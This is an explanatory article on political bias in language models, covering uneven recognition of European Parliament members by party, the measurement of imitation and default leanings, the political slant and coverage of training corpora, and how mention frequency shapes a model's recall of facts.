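# Political bias in language models: uneven knowledge of politicians and the pull towards centre parties

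## What political bias means here and how it is measured

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting which words come next. Research on their political bias has mostly examined which way a model leans, and has usually found that it leans left of centre. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) found a different kind of unevenness in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*. When they gave a model only the names of members of the European Parliament, it could place some of them in the right political group. They interpreted the pattern of correct and incorrect placements as a skew towards centre parties.

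### Knowledge, imitation and default positions

That finding concerns knowledge, which here means only a model's ability to produce correct facts about a politician, such as a party or a country, without help from the user. Knowledge is uneven if the model does this more often for politicians of some parties than of others. It is measured by the recognition rate, which is the share of a group's politicians whose political group the model names correctly when given only their names.

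Bias can also appear in how accurately a model imitates people. Researchers often tell a model to answer as a particular politician or voter, then compare its answers with what real people did. If the match is close for social democrats and loose for nationalists, the model has a bias in accuracy, regardless of what it knows about individuals. Models also take default positions when nobody has told them whom to speak for, and most people mean these positions when they call a chatbot left-wing or right-wing.

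A model can have any one of these biases without the others. In a hypothetical parliament, two parties of fifty members each, Harbour and Hill, disagree on most bills. One model recognises forty Harbour members by name but only five from Hill. Given the party labels, it predicts both parties' votes equally well, and when it votes with no assigned role it sides with each about half the time, so its only bias is in its knowledge of people. A second model recognises all hundred members and also splits its default votes evenly, but it predicts that Hill will oppose every tax and so gets Hill's votes for fuel taxes wrong. A third model recognises everybody and predicts both parties' votes perfectly, but its default vote is with Harbour on every bill.

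In real models, knowledge, imitation and default leaning are rarely so easy to separate. If a model half ignores the instruction to play a Hill member and falls back on its default answer, its imitation will look accurate for whichever party shares that default and poor for the rest. The default leaning then shows up in the data as a gap in imitation. The study by Kreutner and colleagues is useful here because it examined all three: what a model could tell from names, how well it imitated each group's votes, and how it voted when told only to be a helpful assistant.

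Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, distinguish their work from surveys of chatbots' opinions. By their standard, a fair model should predict the texts of all parties equally well. This concerns how well a model can imitate each party, so a model could meet the standard and still express strong opinions by default.

### Where a bias can enter

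In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model works through a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is logarithmic, so it is one bit if the model gave the right piece a probability of one half, and three bits if it gave one eighth. This penalty does not reward political balance. The model learns a politician's party only because remembering it helps to predict text, and it helps more often for a minister than for a backbencher whom few people write about.

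Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant by training it further on requests and suitable responses. Lerner and Yvon consider the biases from instruction tuning easy to explain and control, since a developer can train the model to give a chosen answer to a chosen question, but the biases from pretraining seem to them much more deeply hidden. Surveys are a poor tool for finding these hidden biases. Labat and colleagues, whom Lerner and Yvon cite, found that a base model's survey answers changed too much with the wording of the question to reveal any stable position.

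A model's answer depends on both its training and the text it receives with the question. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a given person. For Charles Goerens, a liberal from Luxembourg, the full prompt used by Kreutner and colleagues includes his gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group. Their name-only prompt includes only his name, so any party the model connects with him must come from its training.

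Many chatbots add retrieval. Software searches the web or a store of documents and passes what it finds to the model, which answers from those pages. The chatbot can then look up an obscure politician's party, but the search brings its own unevenness because somebody has to decide which pages come first. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) leaves web search out of its bias test because search relies on separate systems for retrieval and source selection. Even if such a test finds no bias, a voter learns little from it about how the same chatbot will answer with search switched on.

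### The European Parliament's groups, and which of them are the centre

Voters elect members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from national parties, and most of those parties sit in a group with like-minded parties from other countries. The 2019 to 2024 Parliament had seven groups. The table lists them from left to right, in the order Kreutner and colleagues use, with seat counts for May 2024 from Bernard and Corlin's *Review of the 9th Legislature of the European Parliament* (2024).

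| Group | Politics | Seats | Counted here as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | Democratic socialist and further left | 37 | Outer |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | Social democratic | 140 | Centre |
| Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA) | Green, with some regionalist parties | 72 | Neither |
| Renew Europe (Renew) | Liberal | 102 | Centre |
| European People's Party (EPP) | Christian democratic and conservative | 177 | Centre |
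| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | National conservative | 68 | Outer |
| Identity and Democracy (ID) | Nationalist, far right | 59 | Outer |

Another 50 members belonged to no group. The order is a simplification. Many observers would put the Greens to the left of S&D, and Kreutner and colleagues warn that the order does not hold on every issue. ID dissolved in July 2024, and most of its members joined a new group, Patriots for Europe.

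"Centre parties" here means S&D, Renew and the EPP, and their national counterparts (social democrats, liberals, and Christian democrats or mainstream conservatives). This definition reflects how the three groups worked together in the European Parliament. Bernard and Corlin describe a coalition of the three "at the centre" from July 2019, which the groups formalised in a written agreement in January 2022. By the end of the term, the three groups chaired 16 of the 20 committees, partly to keep groups they considered radical out of positions of responsibility.

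The three centre groups were the three largest, with 419 of 705 seats, so an advantage for the centre is hard to tell apart from an advantage for big, established parties that get a lot of press. Comparing the smaller groups helps a little. The Greens and the ECR had almost the same number of seats, so size alone cannot explain a large gap between them.

Other researchers define the centre differently. Kreutner and colleagues describe S&D, Renew and the Greens as "centrist", which leaves out the EPP, the largest group, so their remark about a skew towards centre parties probably includes the Greens. Lerner and Yvon, who work with speeches from 2009 to 2011, call the Greens and the liberals the centre and treat S&D and the EPP as the traditional left and right. They find that models favour S&D and the EPP over the smaller groups, including those they call the centre. If S&D and the EPP are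 counted as centre parties, the same results show an advantage for most of the centre, but not for the liberals. Comparisons between studies therefore have to use the individual groups rather than labels such as "centre".

### Recorded votes and the weighted F1 score

To check a model's imitation of a politician, researchers need to know what the politician did. Under the European Parliament's rules (2019), members normally vote by show of hands, which leaves no record of how each member voted. In a roll-call vote, Parliament records and publishes each member's choice (FOR, AGAINST or ABSTENTION).

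These votes are not a random sample of what the Parliament decides, because some are recorded only when a political group asks for a roll call. According to *Going on record* (2016), a study of such requests, groups can use them to shape the voting agenda and signal commitment to a policy. The pandemic was an exception, since members voted remotely and the Parliament used roll calls almost throughout.

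Scoring the predictions takes some care, because MEPs mostly vote yes. In the votes that Kreutner and colleagues collected from 2024, about 77% were FOR, 17% AGAINST and 6% ABSTENTION. A program that answers FOR every time, with no idea who anybody is, gets 77% of them right. The weighted F1 score is stricter. It starts from two quantities for each possible answer. Precision is the share of the model's FOR predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of the real FOR votes that the model caught. F1 combines them:

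F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the program that always answers FOR, precision is 0.77 and recall is 1, because it misses no FOR vote. Its F1 on that answer is 1.54 / 1.77, or about 0.87. It never predicts AGAINST or ABSTENTION, so it scores 0 on both. The last step weights each answer by how common it is:

0.77 × 0.87 + 0.17 × 0 + 0.06 × 0 ≈ 0.67

Kreutner and colleagues report 0.666 for this always-FOR baseline, and the small difference comes from rounding the 77%. A model could therefore score 0.67 on these votes without any political knowledge, so only the part of a score above the baseline is worth attention.

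The baseline also varies by party. If a share p of a group's votes are FOR, always answering FOR scores 2p²/(1 + p), which is 0.93 when p is 95% and 0.14 when p is 30%. Parties in a governing coalition vote FOR far more often than opposition parties, so a model that always answers FOR will appear to represent the coalition's positions very accurately. A raw F1 gap between centre and outer groups is therefore weak evidence of bias until one subtracts this effect.

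The average can also hide errors on rare answers. Suppose a model gets every FOR and AGAINST vote right but predicts FOR for every abstention. With the 77/17/6 split, it would still score 0.91. It would be least accurate for the groups that abstain most.

### Measuring a model that speaks for nobody

Researchers can check a model's knowledge and imitation of politicians against facts such as an MEP's group and recorded vote, but they have no such standard for its default positions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that no widely accepted definition of neutrality exists across disciplines, and researchers have settled for several partial measures.

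The oldest method is the questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, a popular example, uses agreement or disagreement with statements about the economy and society to place the respondent on two axes, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. It is quick to run on a model. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight models in 14 languages, sampling 300 set-ups that varied the instructions, the order of the options and the answer format, among other things. Most models came out on the libertarian left on average. But the instructions, the language and the answer format changed the results considerably, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's leaning.

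Developers tend to look at how a model behaves in conversation. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and a second model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason. Anthropic uses paired prompts to check whether a model treats matching political requests differently. These are reasonable tests of whether a model responds respectfully and even-handedly, but they would not detect uneven knowledge, such as a model being able to name the party of every social democrat but of almost no nationalist.

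A third method uses real parliamentary votes. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, with no persona. They gave the models only the operative clauses, which propose an action, because the preamble often argues for it. Comparing a model's votes with each party's recorded votes shows which parties it sides with, without anyone having to define a neutral vote first.

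Chen and colleagues also distinguish a model's ideology from political entity bias, their term for its reaction to names. The usual test is to change only the name in a text. If a model supports a motion under one party's name and opposes the identical motion under another's, the policy cannot explain the difference.

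## Political text in the training data

Most developers do not publish their training text, so research on its politics depends on the few who do. One of them, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, released its OLMo 2 models together with the corpora (bodies of text) used to train them. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the text from each stage of training, estimated how much of it leans left or right, and compared the policy positions in the text with those of the models. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that pretrained models reflect the political biases of their corpora and carry them over into tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

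### Left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents

Pretraining for OLMo 2 had two stages. About 90% of the computation went on Dolma, a 22-terabyte collection of mostly web pages, and the other 10% on Dolmino, which the developers filtered more strictly for quality. Two rounds of instruction tuning followed. The model first learned to reproduce good answers to sample requests (supervised fine-tuning), then learned which of two answers people prefer (preference optimisation).

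Classifying all of this would have cost too much, so Ceron and colleagues sampled the large collections at random. They drew samples of 100,000 and then 200,000 documents from Dolma, and the shares of left- and right-leaning text differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points between the two. Sampling error is therefore a small problem, smaller than misclassification.

The researchers used Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to label each document left, right or neutral. They tested it on 4,434 articles from 94 popular American news sites. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees had placed each article on a seven-point scale from very left to very right, and a third settled disagreements. The model reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of about 0.71. It rarely confused left with right. Its most common error was labelling slanted articles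 neutral, which it did for 32% of the left-leaning articles and 28% of the right-leaning ones.

| Sample | Training stage | Documents | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Pretraining | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Late pretraining | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| SFT-Mix | Supervised fine-tuning | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
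| DPO-Mix | Preference optimisation | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Left-leaning text is more common than right-leaning text in all four samples, although little of the text has any political slant (about 6% of Dolma and under 2% of the supervised fine-tuning data). The gap is very wide in the fine-tuning data, but that comparison is based on only 242 right-leaning documents.

The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. On the test articles, the classifier wrongly labelled 14.1% of neutral pieces as left and 5.5% as right, a ratio of 2.6 to 1, which is close to the 2.8 to 1 in Dolma. Such errors must be far rarer on most web pages, which have nothing to do with politics, because only 4.2% of pages were labelled left. But among pages that discuss politics neutrally, these errors alone could produce more left labels than right.

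The current version of the paper partly addresses this. It covers OLMo 3 and two unrelated model families, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and uses two newer models as the classifier. One of them, Qwen3.5, identified only 51% of the left-leaning test articles but 73% of the right-leaning ones, so it is more likely to understate the left's share than overstate it. Left-leaning documents still outnumber right-leaning ones by factors of 1.66 to 6.28.

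Ceron and colleagues also matched documents to the 94 news sites by web address. Between 80% and 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence of a left lean in the training data than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) lean left.

### No class for the centre

The neutral label covers pages with no political content and political pages with no evident left or right lean. A newspaper column defending a grand coalition might well get the same label as a recipe. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that centrism is a position in its own right, but they had no data to train a reliable classifier for it.

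The researchers examined the topics of 30,000 neutral documents pooled from six datasets. The largest topics included casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, while only 658 documents (2.2%) fell under "Government and Elections". They reasonably conclude that the neutral class is mostly non-political. Still, the classifier labelled only 1.5% of Dolma's documents right-leaning, so neutral text about government could be about as common as all the right-leaning text. Nobody knows how much of that neutral text favours centre parties.

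The results are also hard to apply to Europe because the classifier's current instructions define left as "Democratic/progressive" and right as "Republican/conservative", with American cues such as "pro-choice" and "pro-life". A Christian democrat who defends public health insurance and limits on emissions could be labelled left, and a liberal who wants lower taxes could be labelled right. The study also leaves out non-English text, which includes most writing about European politicians. It supports the claim that left-leaning English text outnumbers right-leaning English text in these corpora, but it cannot show whether centre parties are over-represented.

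### Where the political text comes from

Blogs supply much of the political text in Dolma, and the hosting services BlogSpot and WordPress are the largest sources. Ceron and colleagues found that, within the 25 most common source sites, blogs supplied 17% of Dolma's right-leaning documents and 12% of its left-leaning ones. Highly ranked news outlets supplied 7% of the right-leaning documents and 11% of the left-leaning ones. *The Guardian* and *HuffPost* were the main left-leaning sources, while the online communities FreeRepublic and Townhall were prominent on the right.

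The difference is much larger in the more strictly filtered Dolmino, where highly ranked news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents and 1% of the right-leaning ones. Most of the remaining right-leaning documents came from blogs and two fundamentalist Christian sites, Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. A model trained on this mixture learns right-leaning politics mostly from amateurs and activists, while professional journalism provides part of what it learns about left-leaning politics. This could affect how well it imitates a conservative parliamentarian, even if each side had the same number of documents.

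### From positions in the data to positions in the model

A left-leaning corpus need not produce a left-leaning model. To test the connection, Ceron and colleagues compared data and models on eight policy issues. A second classifier recorded whether each political document supported or opposed a policy. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the score for that policy is

(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). The counts below come from the Dolma sample.

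| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | +0.60 |
| Liberal society | 4,219 | 1,137 | +0.58 |
| Expanded social welfare state | 1,427 | 438 | +0.53 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | +0.23 |
| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 |
| Liberal economic policy | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 |
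| Restrictive financial policy | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 |

"Liberal economic policy" here means free markets and deregulation, and "restrictive financial policy" means budget cuts and less debt. The researchers then put policy statements to the models and scored the answers by issue. In the first version of the paper, the average correlation between data and models was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.88 for the base model and 0.93 after preference optimisation. In the current version, which covers more model families, the average is 0.88.

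These correlations are high, but each is based on eight data points, which split into policies favoured in the data and policies opposed there. A model that supported every policy with a positive score in the table and opposed all the others, always equally strongly, would have a correlation of 0.93 with the scores. The reported correlation therefore shows that the models' views mostly lean in the same direction as the data, but it is weak evidence that a model's views grow stronger as the data become more one-sided.

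It also does little to link a model's answers to its own corpus. The pretraining corpora in the current version are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the eight issues, so OLMo's answers would probably fit the corpus behind Pythia almost as well as the one behind OLMo. Experiments that add text give better evidence that text changes a model's positions. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes a 2026 experiment in which models became more favourable to the Chinese government after researchers continued pretraining them on media coordinated by the Chinese state.

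Researchers disagree about which stage of training contributes most to political bias. Ceron and colleagues found that base models had the same leanings as tuned ones, though weaker, and could not tell whether tuning had strengthened the views or only made the answers more consistent. Lerner and Yvon traced the unequal treatment of parties to pretraining and found that instruction tuning hardly changed it. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes instead that geopolitical bias arises after pretraining. It tested seven pairs of base and chat models by having them choose between countries in matched scenarios. In six pairs, the later training moved the model in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. Choosing between countries is a different task from predicting a party's speeches, so both results could be right, but for political parties the evidence favours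 pretraining.

### Slant and coverage

Slant is the political view that a text expresses. Coverage is how often text mentions a party or politician, regardless of tone. Whether a model recognises a politician's name depends on coverage, because it can connect the name with a party only if the two have appeared together often enough in its training text.

A text's political slant doesn't always match the politics of the people it mentions. A left-leaning article attacking a nationalist leader adds to the left's share of the corpus, but also to the coverage of the nationalist. A local report that a Christian democrat has opened a bridge has no slant and still counts as coverage. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared sentences from strongly partisan websites with sentences from balanced ones. "President" and "Biden" were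 among the word pairs most typical of the sites on the right, as were "President" and "Trump", so a model can learn a lot about a Democrat from right-wing text.

Nobody appears to have published a count of politicians' names by party in an open training corpus. Such corpora include text from Wikipedia and newspapers, and research on those sources gives some idea of what a count might find.

### Wikipedia and newspaper coverage

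Every member of the German Bundestag has a biography on the German Wikipedia. In *Coverage bias on Wikipedia*, Kerkhof and Münster (2017) measured the length of 630 members' biographies in October 2015, when the Christian democrats (CDU/CSU) and social democrats (SPD) governed together. SPD members had the shortest biographies, about half a page shorter than those of CDU/CSU members, which typically ran to about two pages. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for offices held, political experience and the make-up of the electoral district.

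The SPD members' articles may have been shorter because they had done less worth writing about, or because supporters and staff of other parties had padded out more articles. To distinguish between these explanations, Kerkhof and Münster compared the articles with those on the English Wikipedia, which partisans have little reason to edit because few German voters would read about their representative there. The comparison suggested that partisans had written less on behalf of the SPD. This assumes that whatever makes a politician interesting lengthens their German and English articles equally, and the paper is a preliminary draft.

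The SPD was a large centre party in government, yet less was written about its members than about members of the Greens or the Left. This does not fit easily with a simple account in which centre parties or large parties get more text. Kerkhof and Münster cite research on four German news sites in which "SPD" appeared in more headlines than any other party's name. Training data could therefore contain a party's name many times and still include little about its ordinary members.

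Office affected the length of a member's biography much more than party did, with party leaders and cabinet members having far longer ones. Only 170 of the 630 Bundestag members (27%) had an English Wikipedia article, so the training data of a mainly English model would have lacked a Wikipedia biography for most members.

News coverage is similarly concentrated. Vos and Van Aelst's *Does the Political System Determine Media Visibility of Politicians?* compares sixteen countries and finds that a few powerful politicians receive most of the attention, while the majority hardly appear. For the European Parliament, Democratic Audit's *Newspapers focus on who MEPs are rather than on what they do* (2015) reports that leaders of national parties, senior members and committee chairs get more coverage. That pattern would have favoured the three centre groups in the 2019 to 2024 Parliament, since they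 held most of the chairs.

But the same research found that members without a political group got more coverage than those in one, and all the members without a group in the sample were right-wing and Eurosceptic. Meyer and Gattermann (2022), in *Party contestation and news visibility abroad*, studied 64 newspapers in 16 EU countries around the 2019 election and argue that conflict over European integration makes newspapers more likely to cover foreign parties. A training corpus could thus contain a lot about centrist committee chairs and nationalist party leaders, but little about anyone else.

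### Outlets that block training crawlers

Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that move from page to page and save copies. Website owners can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl (a public archive that many developers use) complied.

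A September 2025 check of 3,668 news outlets whose political leaning had been rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an American rating site, found that 58.0% of the neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of the left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked the crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

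The pattern held under another definition of leaning, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared a site's pages on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the strongly partisan sites on either side. The gap is recent. In September 2022, before chatbots became popular, 2.6% of balanced sites and 3.0% of partisan sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

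Newer corpora may therefore contain less moderate journalism. In FineWeb, an English dataset built from Common Crawl, the share of text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. The rise is modest, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused it. The effect on coverage of politicians is even harder to judge. Neutral outlets probably publish much of the routine reporting on parliaments, so ordinary members of all parties could lose more mentions than the national leaders whom partisan sites write about.

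Older copies of pages stay in the archives after a site blocks crawlers. More than a fifth of the text gathered before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, came from sites that now block Common Crawl. An MEP who took office in 2019 therefore has several years of relatively open news coverage that one who arrived in 2024 lacks. Developers also have access to different press coverage of French and German politicians, because *Le Monde* and *Bild*, for example, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while refusing others.

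### How to count politicians by party

Existing tools can count names in training data directly. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted the names of people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the full training corpus of OLMo 3, which contains 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The study used Infini-gram, a search tool that indexes the corpus and then looks up how often a phrase occurs. Indexing took 16 large computers seven days and about 100 terabytes of storage. The same index could be used to count the names of politicians.

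The Comparative Legislators Database provides such a list for national parliaments. It covers more than 67,000 legislators in 16 countries and links them to Wikipedia and Wikidata, a free database of facts. Most party labels are also available. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) reports a party for 98.4% of the speakers. A study of the European Parliament would need its own list of members and their groups, with dates, because politicians change parties.

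Mentions of a politician are hard to count because the name may appear with or without a middle name or title, and the politician may share it with someone else, such as a footballer. Mozafari and colleagues took alternative names from Wikidata and used another language model, GPT-4.1, to discard any that could refer to someone else. For common names, a researcher could instead count only passages that also contain the word "parliament" or the name of the politician's party, since Infini-gram accepts combined searches. Reporting mentions of the name alone separately from mentions alongside the party would be useful, because a model can learn the politician's party only from the latter.

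Wikipedia page views would be an easier substitute for name counts, and the Comparative Legislators Database already holds them, but they may not work for the politicians who matter most here. Mozafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between page-view and name-frequency rankings for people. Their sample contained only the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent of 5,000 names, and such an extreme contrast makes agreement easy. The correlation was 0.56 within the most frequent 200 and 0.003 within the least frequent 200. Most MEPs probably fall between these two groups, in the range the study left out.

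The comparison between parties should use medians, since a few famous leaders would dominate an average. It should also match backbenchers from different groups by country and years of service. If EPP backbenchers still had many more mentions than ECR backbenchers, neither office nor seniority could explain the difference. Comparing the Greens with the ECR would also rule out group size as an explanation.

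## How mentions in text become knowledge of a politician

A language model recalls facts about politicians without looking them up by using its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Facts about different people share the same parameters. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) describes recall in terms of signal and noise. Each training text that mentions a politician alongside a party strengthens the model's link between the two (the signal), while its links for everyone else interfere (the noise). On this account, the model can name the party once the signal exceeds the noise. The account fits the paper's data but is not proven.

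### How training links a name to a party

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "Charles Goerens, a Luxembourg MEP from the Democratic Party, criticised the budget." The model processes the text from left to right, turning the words up to "from the" into a set of internal numbers, which it uses to predict the next word. If the name has not appeared earlier in training, the model will probably spread the probability over several parties. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that similar internal numbers give "Democratic" a higher probability next time.

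One such shift in the parameters has little effect, because later texts are about other things and move the same parameters in other directions. Over hundreds of texts about Goerens, the small shifts add up. His name alone then produces internal numbers from which the model can compute his party, country and office, even in a sentence it has never seen. Each of these links needs its own evidence, so an article that quotes Goerens without naming his party does little to link him to that party.

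Variety in the texts that mention a politician also helps. If a name and a party appear together only in one much-copied list of candidates, the model may learn to continue the list without being able to answer a question about the candidate. News reports, biographies and debates give the model more than one way to learn the same fact.

### Spelling, namesakes and the training cut-off

Emil Radev, a Bulgarian MEP, appears in Bulgarian newspapers as Емил Радев. The two spellings use different alphabets, so the model sees them as different text and has to learn from other evidence that they refer to one person. Until it does, the Bulgarian coverage does little to help it answer questions in English. Radev also shares a surname with Rumen Radev, who became Bulgaria's president in 2017. An article that uses only the surname is therefore likely to be about the president, and it may strengthen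 the wrong link.

Training data also stop at a certain date. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the reported cut-off is 1 June 2024, a few days before that year's European election. Without retrieval, the model cannot know who won a seat, or that the ID group dissolved in July. It also knows less about events shortly before the cut-off, because people go on writing about an event for years after it happens. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) looked at the dates of death that GPT-4.1 gave for 2024 and found that the number per month had fallen below 20 by June.

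A later cut-off only partly solves the problem for politicians who switch parties, because the old articles still name the old party. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports experiments that continued pretraining existing models on updated facts. How often a person or place appeared in the text was the best predictor of whether the model learned the update. Recall improved temporarily for updates about frequently mentioned subjects, but the models barely learned updates about rare ones. A backbencher's change of party is therefore among the hardest facts to add.

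### Counting the relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested the link between text and recall by counting documents. They ran software over 2.1 terabytes of training text to record which people, places and things each document mentioned. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The method is rough, because when they checked 300 documents counted this way by hand, a third contained the full answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

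BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. People who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions with few relevant documents, so those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested cause and effect by training a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those that had few.

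Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject did not predict accuracy. A model could therefore be trained on many newspaper articles that quote a politician and still be unable to name the politician's party if those articles don't mention it.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured the popularity of a subject by its Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, out of 14,000, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and a version of GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models also improved on rare facts, but so slowly that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human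 accuracy.

Research on open models has since confirmed the link between frequency and accuracy. *LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of passages containing both a question's subject and its answer tracks a model's accuracy better than page views do. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 between such joint mentions and accuracy in OLMo-7B. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed an OLMo model through training and found that the link appeared early, grew stronger, and held both within and across languages.

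### What larger models have changed

The strongest models now store most of the rare facts that researchers have tested. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They then asked plain questions without the passage, and counted a fact as recalled only if the model usually got it right in two wordings and in both directions (for example, from name to place and from place to name). When the same two models answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts.

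Most of the remaining gap between rare and popular subjects is in recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Together, these rates mean it directly recalled about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones. When the model reasoned before answering, the recall gap shrank from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

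These results are much better than the forecast by Kandpal and colleagues suggests, although the tests differ. They also help to explain why variety matters, since a model can often complete a rare fact in its original passage but not answer a question about it without that context. Rewording the question made no significant difference, but GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the order of the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. Asking for an MEP's party may therefore give better results than asking for a party's MEPs. But every fact in the test came from Wikipedia, and many ordinary parliamentarians have no English article there.

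Smith and colleagues found a much larger gap with a harder task. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 publications. For 16 of the models, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

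P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of publications on the topic. The curve explains about 60% of the variation in scores. Exact references are harder to remember than a politician's party, so the curve's numbers do not apply to MEPs, but its shape is a reasonable starting point.

### An invented example with two parties

Take the invented parties Harbour and Hill again, now with 100 members each. Count a mention whenever a training document names both a member and the member's party. The median is 2,000 mentions for Harbour and 50 for Hill. Assume that a model's chance of recalling the party of a member with n mentions is

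n / (n + 200)

This gives a 50% chance at 200 mentions. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of n, as is the curve for scholarly references.

| Members of each party | Harbour: mentions each | Harbour: chance of recall | Hill: mentions each | Hill: chance of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 least mentioned | 200 | 50% | 5 | 2% |
| 60 in the middle | 2,000 | 91% | 50 | 20% |
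| 20 most mentioned | 20,000 | 99% | 500 | 71% |
| **Expected number recognised** | | **84** | | **27** |

The model recognises about three times as many Harbour members as Hill members, even though the formula doesn't include party, policy or tone. If the parties swapped mention counts, Hill would have the advantage.

Harbour is ahead in every case, but the size of the gap depends on the assumed curve. A stronger model that needs only 20 mentions for an even chance would recognise 98 Harbour members and 66 Hill members. If the even chance stayed at 200 mentions but recall rose as gently with mentions as it does with publications in the curve Smith and colleagues fitted, the numbers would be 61 and 43.

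Guessing could widen the gap. Mallen and colleagues found that when a question has few possible answers, models often give the most common one. If the model in the table answered "Harbour" whenever it could not recall a party, it would get all 100 Harbour members right and still only 27 from Hill. A model can also infer a politician's nationality from the form of their name, then reasonably guess that country's biggest party. A high recognition rate for a large party may therefore include lucky guesses. If it does, the model would also wrongly assign members of other parties to that party.

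### Facts drawn out of a model's memory

Tests with fixed questions cover only what researchers thought to ask. Researchers can instead ask a model for facts about one subject, then about every subject named in the answer, and so on. Ghosh and colleagues analysed GPTKB v1.5, a database built this way from GPT-4.1's answers. It contains 100 million statements about 6.1 million subjects, including about 1.2 million people.

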